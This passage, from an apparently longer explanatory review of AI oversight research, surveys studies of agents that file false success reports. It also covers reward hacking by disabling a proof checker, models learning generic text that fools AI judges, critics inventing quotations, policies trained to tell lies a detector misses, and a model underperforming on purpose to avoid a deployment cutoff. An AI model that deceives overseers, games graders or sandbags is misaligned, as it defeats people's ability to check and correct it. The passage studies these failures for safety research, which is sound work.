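Among runs with a clear verdict, the share with misleading reports ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-6 Astra at 1.7%. Most of the misleading reports were plain false claims. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads.

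The tasks were designed to provoke false reports, so rates in everyday use may be lower. The figures also depend on one judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was among the nine models tested, and about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's runs received no clear verdict. Still, the low rates for some models show that an agent can report honestly under these pressures. The cabinet example shows why task scores alone are a poor way to teach agents to do this.

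### Evidence outside the trajectory

Even a complete trajectory can leave out important facts. It may show that an agent deleted a directory without showing whether a backup exists.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that switched off the check that rejects invalid proofs in a theorem-proving task, submitted an invalid proof and received full marks. The agent had earlier tried to edit stored build files, but this had no effect on its score. To know that the attempt had no effect, an investigator needs to know which files the grading program used, and the agent's trajectory doesn't contain this information.

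In a small test, a language model that read only the task, the trajectory and the outcome recognised reward hacking with 36% accuracy. BenchShield, which also uses records from the grading system, was right in 96% of the 126 runs on which it gave a verdict, but it gave none on another 18. The extra records may not explain the whole difference, because BenchShield also applies fixed rules and uses specialised AI auditors.

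### The same problem in robots

In robotics, people can often see side effects on video. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, compared three reward models for robots with people's judgments of real attempts. The reward models ranked pairs of attempts the same way people did 72 to 77% of the time when the task was picking up and placing objects. Their accuracy fell as tasks became more complex, to between 52% and 62% for tool use, which is not far above guessing.

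In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three reward models kept raising their scores as the lid approached the table. The researchers blame a shortage of failed attempts in the training data. In successful attempts, getting closer to the goal and behaving well go together, so a reward model can't learn to tell them apart.

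People noticed the problems, but the reward models generalised badly, which better examples can help with. Describing typical failures to one of the models in words barely changed its accuracy. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding scores for each moment of a failed attempt improved it by about 10% even on the hardest tasks. Developers of software agents could likewise collect runs that succeed but do damage, provided somebody has recognised the damage.

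Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 evaluators on videos of real robots. The best ones ranked whole attempts well enough to choose among them. Their moment-by-moment scores were less reliable, because they reflected how far along the attempt was more than whether the robot had met the task's conditions. None of the 27 gave any signal when the camera view needed to judge the attempt was missing. If such an evaluator scored a video of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, it would give no warning that the video didn't show the grasp.

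### Penalising impact directly

Before language models became capable agents, researchers tried to discourage side effects without having to recognise each one, by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an agent changed the world too much. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed one of the best-known versions in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. The penalty depends on how much the agent's actions change its ability to achieve other goals.

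The developer first chooses $n$ auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Doing nothing for one step is written $\varnothing$. Up to a scaling factor, the agent's reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

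where $R$ is the ordinary task reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The absolute value means that the agent pays for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. This discourages it from acquiring more power than the task requires.

The table uses invented numbers for the agent that ran out of disk space. The three auxiliary goals are to analyse the experiment, store a large dataset and run some tests. The middle columns give the value the agent could still achieve for each goal.

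| Action | Task reward | Analyse experiment | Store dataset | Run tests | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Delete temporary files | 1 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Delete the experiment | 1 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, deleting the temporary files earns 1 − 0.33 = 0.67, and deleting the experiment earns 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. The agent therefore deletes the temporary files, although both deletions earn the same task reward. With $\lambda = 2$, even the harmless deletion earns −0.33, so the agent does nothing. If there are no temporary files and $\lambda$ is below 0.2, deleting the experiment earns more than doing nothing. The developer has to choose a $\lambda$ large enough to prevent damage but small enough to let the agent work.

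Nobody had to tell this agent that the experiment was valuable. The penalty works even without the first goal, because deleting the experiment frees enough space to greatly increase the agent's ability to store data.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a set of grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward by creating or removing patterns of cells, but a careless move can start a chain reaction that destroys other patterns. With a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss of performance. The result was encouraging for worlds larger than the earlier toy examples, but SafeLife is still far simpler than a computer connected to the internet.

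### Compared with what?

A penalty for change needs a baseline, the state of the world against which it measures change. If the baseline is the state at the start of the task, the penalty also counts changes that the agent did not cause. For example, if colleagues save new files on a shared server while the agent works, the penalty counts those files, which gives the agent a reason to stop colleagues from saving them.

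A developer could instead penalize the agent for differences between the world as it is and the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) shows how this can backfire. In its example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting the reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

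Attainable utility preservation avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so breaking it would count as a change. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent schedules a job to delete files overnight. It receives a penalty for scheduling the job only if its estimates of $Q_i$ reflect the deletion. From then on, doing nothing means letting the job run, so the agent has no incentive to cancel it.

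No baseline distinguishes wanted changes from unwanted ones. An agent that deletes an old database gets the same penalty whether a user asked it to or it acted on its own initiative. Some harms also barely affect the agent's ability to reach other goals, as with the false police tip, which could have wasted detectives' time.

No published experiment appears to have trained a language-model agent with an attainable utility penalty. The agent would have to estimate, for every command it might type, how well it could then achieve unrelated goals on computers and websites it can only partly observe. In SafeLife, a neural network could learn these estimates by training on many small grids.

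Comparing a computer's files before and after a run is much easier and reveals changes that the agent never mentioned, but somebody still has to decide which changes the task required. In their safety audit, Rahman and colleagues had two AI judges decide whether each suspicious action was necessary and reversible. One judge found nearly five times as many damaging runs among the successful ones as the other did.

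## Critics, debate and rubrics: helping the evaluator find errors

People often recognise a flaw they would not have found themselves. A reviewer reading the record of an agent's work may need an hour to find the command that deleted an experiment, but only a minute to check a note that identifies it. Researchers therefore train AI systems to write such notes for the evaluator, whose better-informed judgments then become training data. This is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people struggle to judge alone.

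### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise summaries. In one example from their data, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was a video game.

Labellers then listed every flaw they could find in a set of summaries. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model. Those who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws. When the model had written the summary, so any flaws were ordinary mistakes, unassisted labellers criticised 54% of summaries and assisted ones criticised 78%.

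The researchers also tested deliberate deception. They asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, and to record the flaw. Labellers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it.

Labellers also made more invalid criticisms with assistance, about 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23 without it, because they made more criticisms overall. They did not become noticeably less careful, since the writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones.

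Even so, a gain of this size could matter a great deal in training. In the earlier worked example, evaluators who overlook the problem pick the misleading answer 80% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If they catch the problem 27% of the time, misleading answers win 0.73 × 0.8 = 58% of comparisons, and training raises the model's rate of misleading answers from 10% to 77%. If they catch it 45% of the time, misleading answers win 44% of comparisons, and training lowers the rate from 10% to about 1%. Training reduces misleading answers when the detection rate is above 37.5%. This calculation is only an illustration, since Saunders and colleagues measured which flaws labellers wrote down and did not train a model on their judgments.

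### Flaws that a model recognises but does not state

A critic helps only if it states the flaws it recognises. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, they had the model criticise both answers and kept the one whose criticism people judged less serious.

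For summaries, the model's own ratings led to better choices than its critiques did, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The models therefore seem to have recognised flaws they did not explain, although the ratings may also have relied on clues such as the writing style of a careless labeller. On addition problems and a reading test, the critiques did better than the ratings.

A later OpenAI experiment found that classifiers can miss bugs that AI critics catch. Researchers trained classifiers to detect whether somebody had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics caught the bug about 54% of the time.

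### CriticGPT

That experiment was part of OpenAI's work on CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained it on requests and answers from ChatGPT's training data (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

OpenAI used contractors' rankings of code critiques to train a reward model, which it then used to train CriticGPT. The contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had found it during a review, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked their own description together with three AI critiques of the altered code.

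The critic is therefore also trained with a reward model, and might learn to write critiques that only sound right. The inserted bugs reduce this risk because the contractor knows about at least one real problem that a good critique should mention. Critics trained only on unaltered code performed much worse. The researchers attribute this to contractors disagreeing more about which critique was better.

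In one test, a user wanted a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with that name. A different folder whose name only starts with "/safedir" would also pass this check, and CriticGPT correctly flagged this as a security flaw. It also flagged that the function could only read files, although the user had not asked for anything else.

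McAleese and colleagues compared its critiques with those written by contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors then judged the critiques without knowing who had written them.

| Comparison | Kind of bug | Preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a human reviewer | Deliberately inserted | More than 80% |
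| CriticGPT or a human reviewer | Ordinary ChatGPT mistakes | 63% |
| Reviewer with CriticGPT or reviewer alone | Ordinary ChatGPT mistakes | 60% |

A person had already caught every ordinary mistake in this table, so these results can't show whether CriticGPT finds what people overlook. A better test used ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of them not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second reviewers rated supposedly flawless answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The gap may overstate the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and reading the critique may have led some reviewers to give a lower rating.

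CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that list more problems catch more real bugs but report more false ones, and nobody knows which balance produces the best training data. Reviewers working with CriticGPT were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims, though still more than unassisted reviewers.

The critics gave no significant help with some of the hardest mistakes. Reviewers had 20 minutes to pick the working program from two solutions to a competition problem, and could not run the code. McAleese and colleagues had generated many programs to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but gave an early version of the critic only one attempt at each critique. They suspect this difference in effort explains the result.

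They also did not train a new policy on the assisted reviews. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent errors of its own.

### Critics of critics

If people struggle to tell whether a critique is right, a second critic could help them judge it. Saunders and colleagues suggest training these critics of critics through recursive reward modelling. In this method, developers train an assistant on a task that people can evaluate, use it to help people evaluate a harder task, and repeat.

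Recursive reward modelling works only if each assistant's output is easier to judge than the work it comments on. Saunders and colleagues doubt that this is always true. To evaluate a climate change plan, for example, people may have to answer difficult economic questions, and some of those answers may depend on forecasts of climate change. McAleese and colleagues call critiques the first step of recursive reward modelling, but do not know whether critiques can support further steps.

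### Why lying might be harder than refuting a lie

Debate sets two AI systems against each other. In the version proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one has given the most true and useful information. Since one system wins and the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

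Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska, and the other suggests Bali. The first system objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can now decide without having had to think of the passport problem alone.

Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrate it with counting primes. Suppose a system claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. Its opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper half of the range. If the two counts add up to the false total, at least one must be wrong, and the opponent picks that half to divide again. After about 20 steps they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

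To make the argument general, the authors replace the human judge with a fast algorithm $H$. For a question $q$, the first system makes a claim $x$ and its opponent raises an objection $y$. The first system can win if

$$\exists x\; \forall y\;\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

which means that some claim survives every possible objection. Each further round adds another step to the formula. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE. This class contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the solution takes exponentially long. Without a debate, the same judge could only check solutions to problems in NP, a class that researchers believe is much smaller.

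The proof assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power, but a real opponent may not know which half of the range contains the lie. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) designs protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward even with limited computation. But *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that a method for certifying answers does not show that training can teach a model to find them.

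### Debates about a text that the judge cannot read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues also used. Two language models read a story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it, so one deliberately defended a false answer. The judge saw the question and the arguments but not the story. The researchers compared debate with guessing and with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

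| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive, for example by generating 16 versions and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became less accurate when a single consultant grew more persuasive, but more accurate when both debaters did. This is encouraging for training, because a policy rewarded for persuading would gain more from being truthful if an opponent could reply.

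The contrast may partly come from a gullible judge. A speaker in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* says the AI judge in earlier consultancy experiments believed the lone arguer about 90% of the time. The speaker's team repeated the comparison with a better-calibrated judge and debaters trained to win. The resulting paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), reports that judges still became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained.

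Khan and colleagues let debaters quote the story and used a tool to mark which quotations were genuine. They concede that without this tool, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the judge reliable evidence. That would help an evaluator who hasn't seen all of the work, but not necessarily one who has seen everything and doesn't understand it.

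Results have been weaker without such an information gap. As Kenton and colleagues recount, early studies with human debaters found no significant benefit from debate on QuALITY, and a 2024 study in which weak AI judges assessed stronger models had mixed results.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions that might explain these differences. A stronger model answered programming problems or logic puzzles, and a weaker judge saw the whole problem and the answer and decided whether the answer was right. The models argued only for answers they had chosen themselves, so the errors were ordinary mistakes.

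Adding a critic made the judge accept wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the answers much less often once a critic was present. With only five pairings, this explanation is plausible but not established.

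The debaters' replies to each other added nothing measurable, so a single critique gave almost the full benefit at a lower cost.

### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues used debate during training in the same mathematics experiment where a Gemini model had learned to fool a weaker judge. This time, the model both wrote solutions and criticised them. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, $r$, and the critic's reward was $1 - r$.

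Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic did not become honest, however. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded and had learned to quibble over the wording of problems, because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected a solution. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote at such length that it won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. They think debate training will usually produce critics that fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

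When the judge was too weak to solve the problems itself, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and improved accuracy, even though the solver's replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

Kenton and colleagues also tested deliberate deception by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, probably because a correct solution was the easier way to win. They call this a mild test, and it provides little evidence about a model that has learned to deceive.

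Another experiment shows how hard it is for a critic to pass on what it knows about an error. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear training signal, or too reluctant to change its verdict.

*ReCrit* (2026) trains models to respond well to criticism. It compares a model's answer to a science question before and after a round of criticism, rewarding a change from wrong to right and penalising a change from right to wrong. This made models with 4 and 9 billion parameters more accurate after criticism. But the method can't be applied directly to failures that nobody has identified, because the reward depends on knowing the right answer.

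### Turning a checklist into a reward

A rubric breaks an evaluation into smaller questions. A grader, usually an AI model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and one common form of reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

Suppose a rubric for advice about a painkiller gives 4 points for stating the maximum dose, 3 for warning about alcohol and 3 for explaining when to see a doctor. An answer that covers only the dose and alcohol gets 7 of the 10 points. Length and a confident tone earn nothing by themselves, and the developer can see what the answer missed. But an answer that covers all three and also invents a side effect still gets full marks. The developer could add a criterion that every statement must be true, but then the grader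 has to find the false one, which is the original problem.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, built an AI grader that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on each criterion of a rubric. They kept 10 of their original 24 criteria, partly because the grader gave nearly every video top marks on several of the others. Such criteria would contribute little to training. In group relative policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm that Yang and colleagues describe, the policy learns from how each answer's reward differs from the average for the same prompt, so a criterion on which all the answers get the same mark doesn't affect which ones score above average.

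The grader was also too generous on average, exceeding a researcher's reference scores by 0.67 points on criteria that depended on the picture and 0.24 points on the others. A version built on a GPT model showed almost no average bias, so the problem may be specific to the Gemini model the team used.

### Graders that explain their verdicts

Reasoning reward models write out an analysis before giving a score. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment worked this way, and the reasoning gave some protection. When the researchers switched off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its written verdict to fewer than 50 words, the solver learned to fool it faster.

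The reasoning became shallower during training without a critic. The judge's verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge accepted more unjustified claims. The judge itself never changed, but the solver had learned to write text that led it to check less.

Much of this text was generic. The solver added comments that imitated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training nearly every solution contained them. These solutions earned high rewards even when their answers were wrong. This trick works on any problem, while a mathematical method works only on some. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is why learning to fool the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did.

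They also tried showing the judge two solutions at once, hoping that a correct one would expose a wrong one. The solver learned to fool the judge even faster, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness.

### When the assistant is wrong

An evaluator who trusts a wrong critique may give a worse label than one who had no help. Dong and colleagues tested this by planting errors in their AI grader's scores. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on their own, then saw the AI's scores and explanations and could revise their ratings. They had been warned that the assistant could be wrong, but did not know that the researchers had changed some scores by at least two points. The final analysis covered 26 planted errors.

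The experts disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time, and with correct AI scores 10% of the time. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. They recognised excessive praise more often than excessive criticism (51% versus 40%).

The experts seldom changed their own ratings, revising 17% after seeing a correct AI score and 21% after seeing a planted error. Committing to a rating first probably protected them from bad advice, but it may also have limited the benefit of good advice. On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. No comparison group rated the videos twice without AI, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

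In the CriticGPT study, reviewers started with the AI's critique already filled in. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. Saunders and colleagues' results suggest a similar pattern. Assisted labellers used about as many of the model's criticisms as unassisted labellers found in total, but reported only about 50% more criticisms overall. They must therefore have written roughly half as many of their own as unassisted labellers did. Some of this drop is harmless, because nobody needs to write down a flaw that is already listed. But people may also search less carefully for flaws the critic has missed.

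A critic can make up for gaps in people's knowledge. One video in Dong and colleagues' study placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI noticed the error, which all 12 experts had missed.

The greater danger is a blind spot that the critic shares with the policy. If both come from the same model and it has learned something false, the critic will accept the error when the policy states it. Training can also create blind spots. CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the bugs its contractors had inserted.

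Training then favours whatever the critic misses. Suppose 10% of answers are misleading before training, and a critic raises the detection rate from 27% to 45% for most of them but doesn't help with one kind, which makes up a tenth of them. Under the same assumptions as before, training reduces the misleading answers that the critic helps detect from 9% of all answers to 0.7%, while the other kind grows from 1% to about 25%. A developer who used the same critic to check the trained model would conclude that misleading answers had almost disappeared.

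## Lie detectors and confessions: rewarding honesty separately

A critic judges an answer from the outside, but the model that wrote the answer may have had information that contradicts it, like the shopping assistant that promised features its product data ruled out. Researchers have tried two ways of using such information. One is a lie detector, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether an answer is deceptive. The other is a confession, a second output in which the model reports whether it followed its instructions. Both give developers a signal about honesty that they can't get from comparing two answers. But training can teach a model to do well on either signal while remaining dishonest.

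### A lie detector for labellers

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a labelling process with two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a deceptive answer when they don't notice the deception. Expensive labellers notice it, but the developer can't afford to have them check every answer. Instead, the developer has them label a small sample, trains a lie detector on those labels and runs it on the remaining answers. An expensive labeller reviews each answer the detector flags, and the cheap labellers label the rest.

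To test this process, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples written by language models. Each example has background information, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, a company's internal log records that its app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it and mentions that app usage is up 12%. They counted an answer as deceptive only if the background information directly contradicted it, so misleading omissions didn't count.

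The detector was a logistic regression on the internal activity of a small Llama model, recorded halfway through its layers at the end of the answer. The researchers trained it on 5% of the examples, about 3,250, which stood for the expensive sample. No people labelled the others. A formula made the choices, based on these rewards:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| A lie that the detector misses | 2 |
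| The truth | 1 |
| A lie that the detector flags | −1 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a missed lie beats the truth in 73% of comparisons and a flagged lie in 12%. (The paper gives 5% for flagged lies, which doesn't match its own rewards.)

False alarms waste the expensive labellers' time, so a developer has a financial reason to make the detector less sensitive. That lowers its hit rate, the share of lies it flags. The detector caught about 91% of lies when the researchers allowed it to flag 1% of truthful answers, and about 68% when they allowed 0.1%.

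The process may also save less money than it seems to. Every pair in DolusChat contains a lie, so a detector that catches 80% of lies would send about 80% of pairs to the expensive labellers. The saving would be larger if lies were rare. Cundy and Gleave tried a variant in which these labellers don't review flagged answers, and got similar results with far fewer of their labels.

### How often the trained models lied

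Cundy and Gleave trained policies on these labels using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) and DPO. In GRPO, the policy writes its own answers during training and a reward model scores them. In DPO, the policy learns only from the fixed pairs in the dataset. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained policies' answers were deceptive. Its judgments matched human labels 91% of the time.

These are the results for three of the policies, each tested on 100 prompts:

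| Training method | Detector's hit rate | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying jumped to more than 85% of the policy's answers once the hit rate fell below about 70 to 75%, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of these lies. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the hit rate fell, but it stayed below 25% of answers at realistic hit rates.

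### Why the hit rate and the KL penalty matter so much

A detector that catches 57% of lies should seem good enough to discourage lying. If the detector catches a share $h$ of lies, a policy that lies indiscriminately earns on average

$$2(1-h) - h = 2 - 3h$$

Telling the truth earns 1 point, so lying indiscriminately earns more than honesty only if the detector's hit rate is below a third. At a hit rate of 57%, it would earn about 0.3 points on average. The GRPO policy instead learned to tell lies that the detector misses, which earn 2 points each. The detector's hit rate on the dataset's lies is therefore a poor guide to its hit rate on the lies that the policy eventually tells.

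Williams and colleagues' model similarly learned to aim harmful replies at the few simulated users who approved of them.

A missed lie gets a higher reward than the truth, so raising the detector's hit rate doesn't remove the incentive to lie unless it reaches 100%. The hit rate mainly affects how much the reward model learns about which lies go unflagged. At 57%, its training data includes many unflagged lies that win their comparisons. There are few at 95%, so the reward model may never learn to reward a particular kind of lie.

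Another of Cundy and Gleave's experiments supports this explanation. They replaced the reward model with a more powerful one that had learned from the exact rewards, and the policies generally lied more at the same hit rate. Honest behaviour thus depended partly on the reward model's failure to learn something true about the labels. Larger models usually need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which would weaken this protection, but detectors tend to become more accurate as models grow. Cundy and Gleave compared models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend.

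The other protection is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a starting model that is mostly honest. Suppose a reward model has learned the exact rewards, so that a missed lie scores 1 point more than the truth. Optimal training then multiplies the odds of telling the lie by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. That is about 2.7 for $\beta = 1$, about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$, and nearly 500 million for $\beta = 0.05$. A lie that the starting model almost never tells therefore stays rare under a strong penalty but can become the usual response under a weak one.

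The experiments are consistent with this. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, policies trained with $\beta$ below 0.05 told undetected lies in about 90% of their answers, and these lies became rarer as $\beta$ increased. When it caught about 90%, $\beta$ made much less difference. However, the KL penalty rewards similarity to the starting model rather than truth, so it would also preserve a dishonest model's habits. Cundy and Gleave aren't sure that a strong penalty is practical for the largest models, and they add that developers of reasoning models now use ever smaller ones.

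Models trained with DPO probably stayed more honest because they never try out their own answers during training. They train on one pair of answers per question, so they learn roughly how often lies are preferred, but not which lies escape detection. However, online methods such as GRPO usually produce better models.

These results come from one dataset and simulated labellers, and the detector learned from the same kind of lies it later had to catch. Cundy and Gleave recommend hit rates above 90%, which may be hard to reach for deception that arises naturally. The probe Wen and colleagues tried on their RLHF-trained model did little better than chance.

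### Internal features as a direct reward

Cundy and Gleave used their detector only to label data, but other researchers have used readings of a model's internal activity as the reward itself. *Features as Rewards* (2026) applies this to hallucinations (made-up facts). The policy learns to interrupt itself after stating something false and either retract or correct the claim. One probe scores the retractions and another scores the corrections. Retracting is probably easier to learn, because the policy only has to identify the doubtful claim and say it is uncertain, whereas a correction also requires the right fact.

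The probes don't measure the answer's other qualities, so a language model scores those against a rubric, and the total reward is the product of the scores. A well-written intervention therefore still gets a low reward if the probe rates it as wrong. The method reduced hallucinations by 58%, although this figure includes the benefit of drawing 32 samples and keeping the best.

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) explores a similar reward for systems that look up documents before they answer. According to the paper, earlier work mostly used such internal signals to detect false statements afterwards or to steer a model while it answered.

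In both *Features as Rewards* and Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the classifier uses the original model's activations, not those of the policy being trained. Training therefore can't change how the classifier scores a given text, but it can still change which texts the policy writes. Hallucinations may also be easier to reduce than the lies in DolusChat. A made-up fact is often just a bad guess, and a policy loses little by retracting it, whereas the labellers in DolusChat prefer the lie.

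### A second output with its own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that asks the model for the missing information. After the model has answered a user, a system message requests a report with three parts:

- a list of the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed
- an assessment of whether it followed each one, with evidence
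- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls

The answer and the report earn separate rewards. The answer's reward covers the usual correctness, helpfulness, style and safety. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty and completeness. If the model cheated on a test and its answer earned full marks, it keeps those marks and earns an additional reward for admitting in the report that it cheated.

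In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model had trouble counting exactly, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence even where the count was wrong. In its confession, it listed the word counts as an instruction it had not followed.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks unlike those in training. The tests were meant to provoke reward hacking, broken instructions, hallucinations and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. Averaged over the tests, the model broke an instruction and did not confess it in 4.4% of cases.

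That figure is a share of all answers, including those with no violation. If the model broke instructions in 60% of its answers, it would have left about 7% of its violations out of its confessions. If it broke them in 20%, it would have left out 22%. Unreported violations were uncommon in these tests, but a developer can't tell from this figure alone how far to trust a report of good behaviour.

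### Why confessing might be easier than lying

The reward model that judges confessions can also make mistakes, so the policy might learn to fool it too. In the post *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI explain why they don't expect this. They compare confessing to using an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and keep what it gained.

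Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt succeeds 10% of the time, while a trick fools the grader 50% of the time. The policy will learn the trick. When it writes the confession, it can deny the trick or admit to it. Even if the second grader also falls for a denial half the time, the admission is easy to prove, because the policy can point to the line of code that does the cheating. In general, confessing pays when

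$$v > d$$

where $v$ is the chance that the grader accepts a true admission and $d$ is the chance that it accepts a false denial.

OpenAI tested the argument with tasks like the letter with alternating sentence lengths, deliberately using a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The policy learned to give answers that fooled this grader, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. Its confessions improved over the same period, and by the end it admitted to nearly all of its failures.

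This is good evidence that a grader too weak to judge the work can still sometimes judge a confession. But wrong word counts are unusually easy to confirm once someone points them out.

In a later analysis using an improved version of the training, Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after training. The trained model more often listed its bad behaviour as a failure to follow an instruction, whereas the untrained model had often only expressed uncertainty. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because even the untrained model rarely confessed to things it hadn't done.

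On one test, confessions instead seemed to become less complete after training. The model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. The researchers found that most of the incomplete confessions were borderline cases, in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explain that it had done so to stay under the limit. A developer reading such a confession would learn about the errors but not about the motive, which is more worrying.

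### Violations that stay out of the confession

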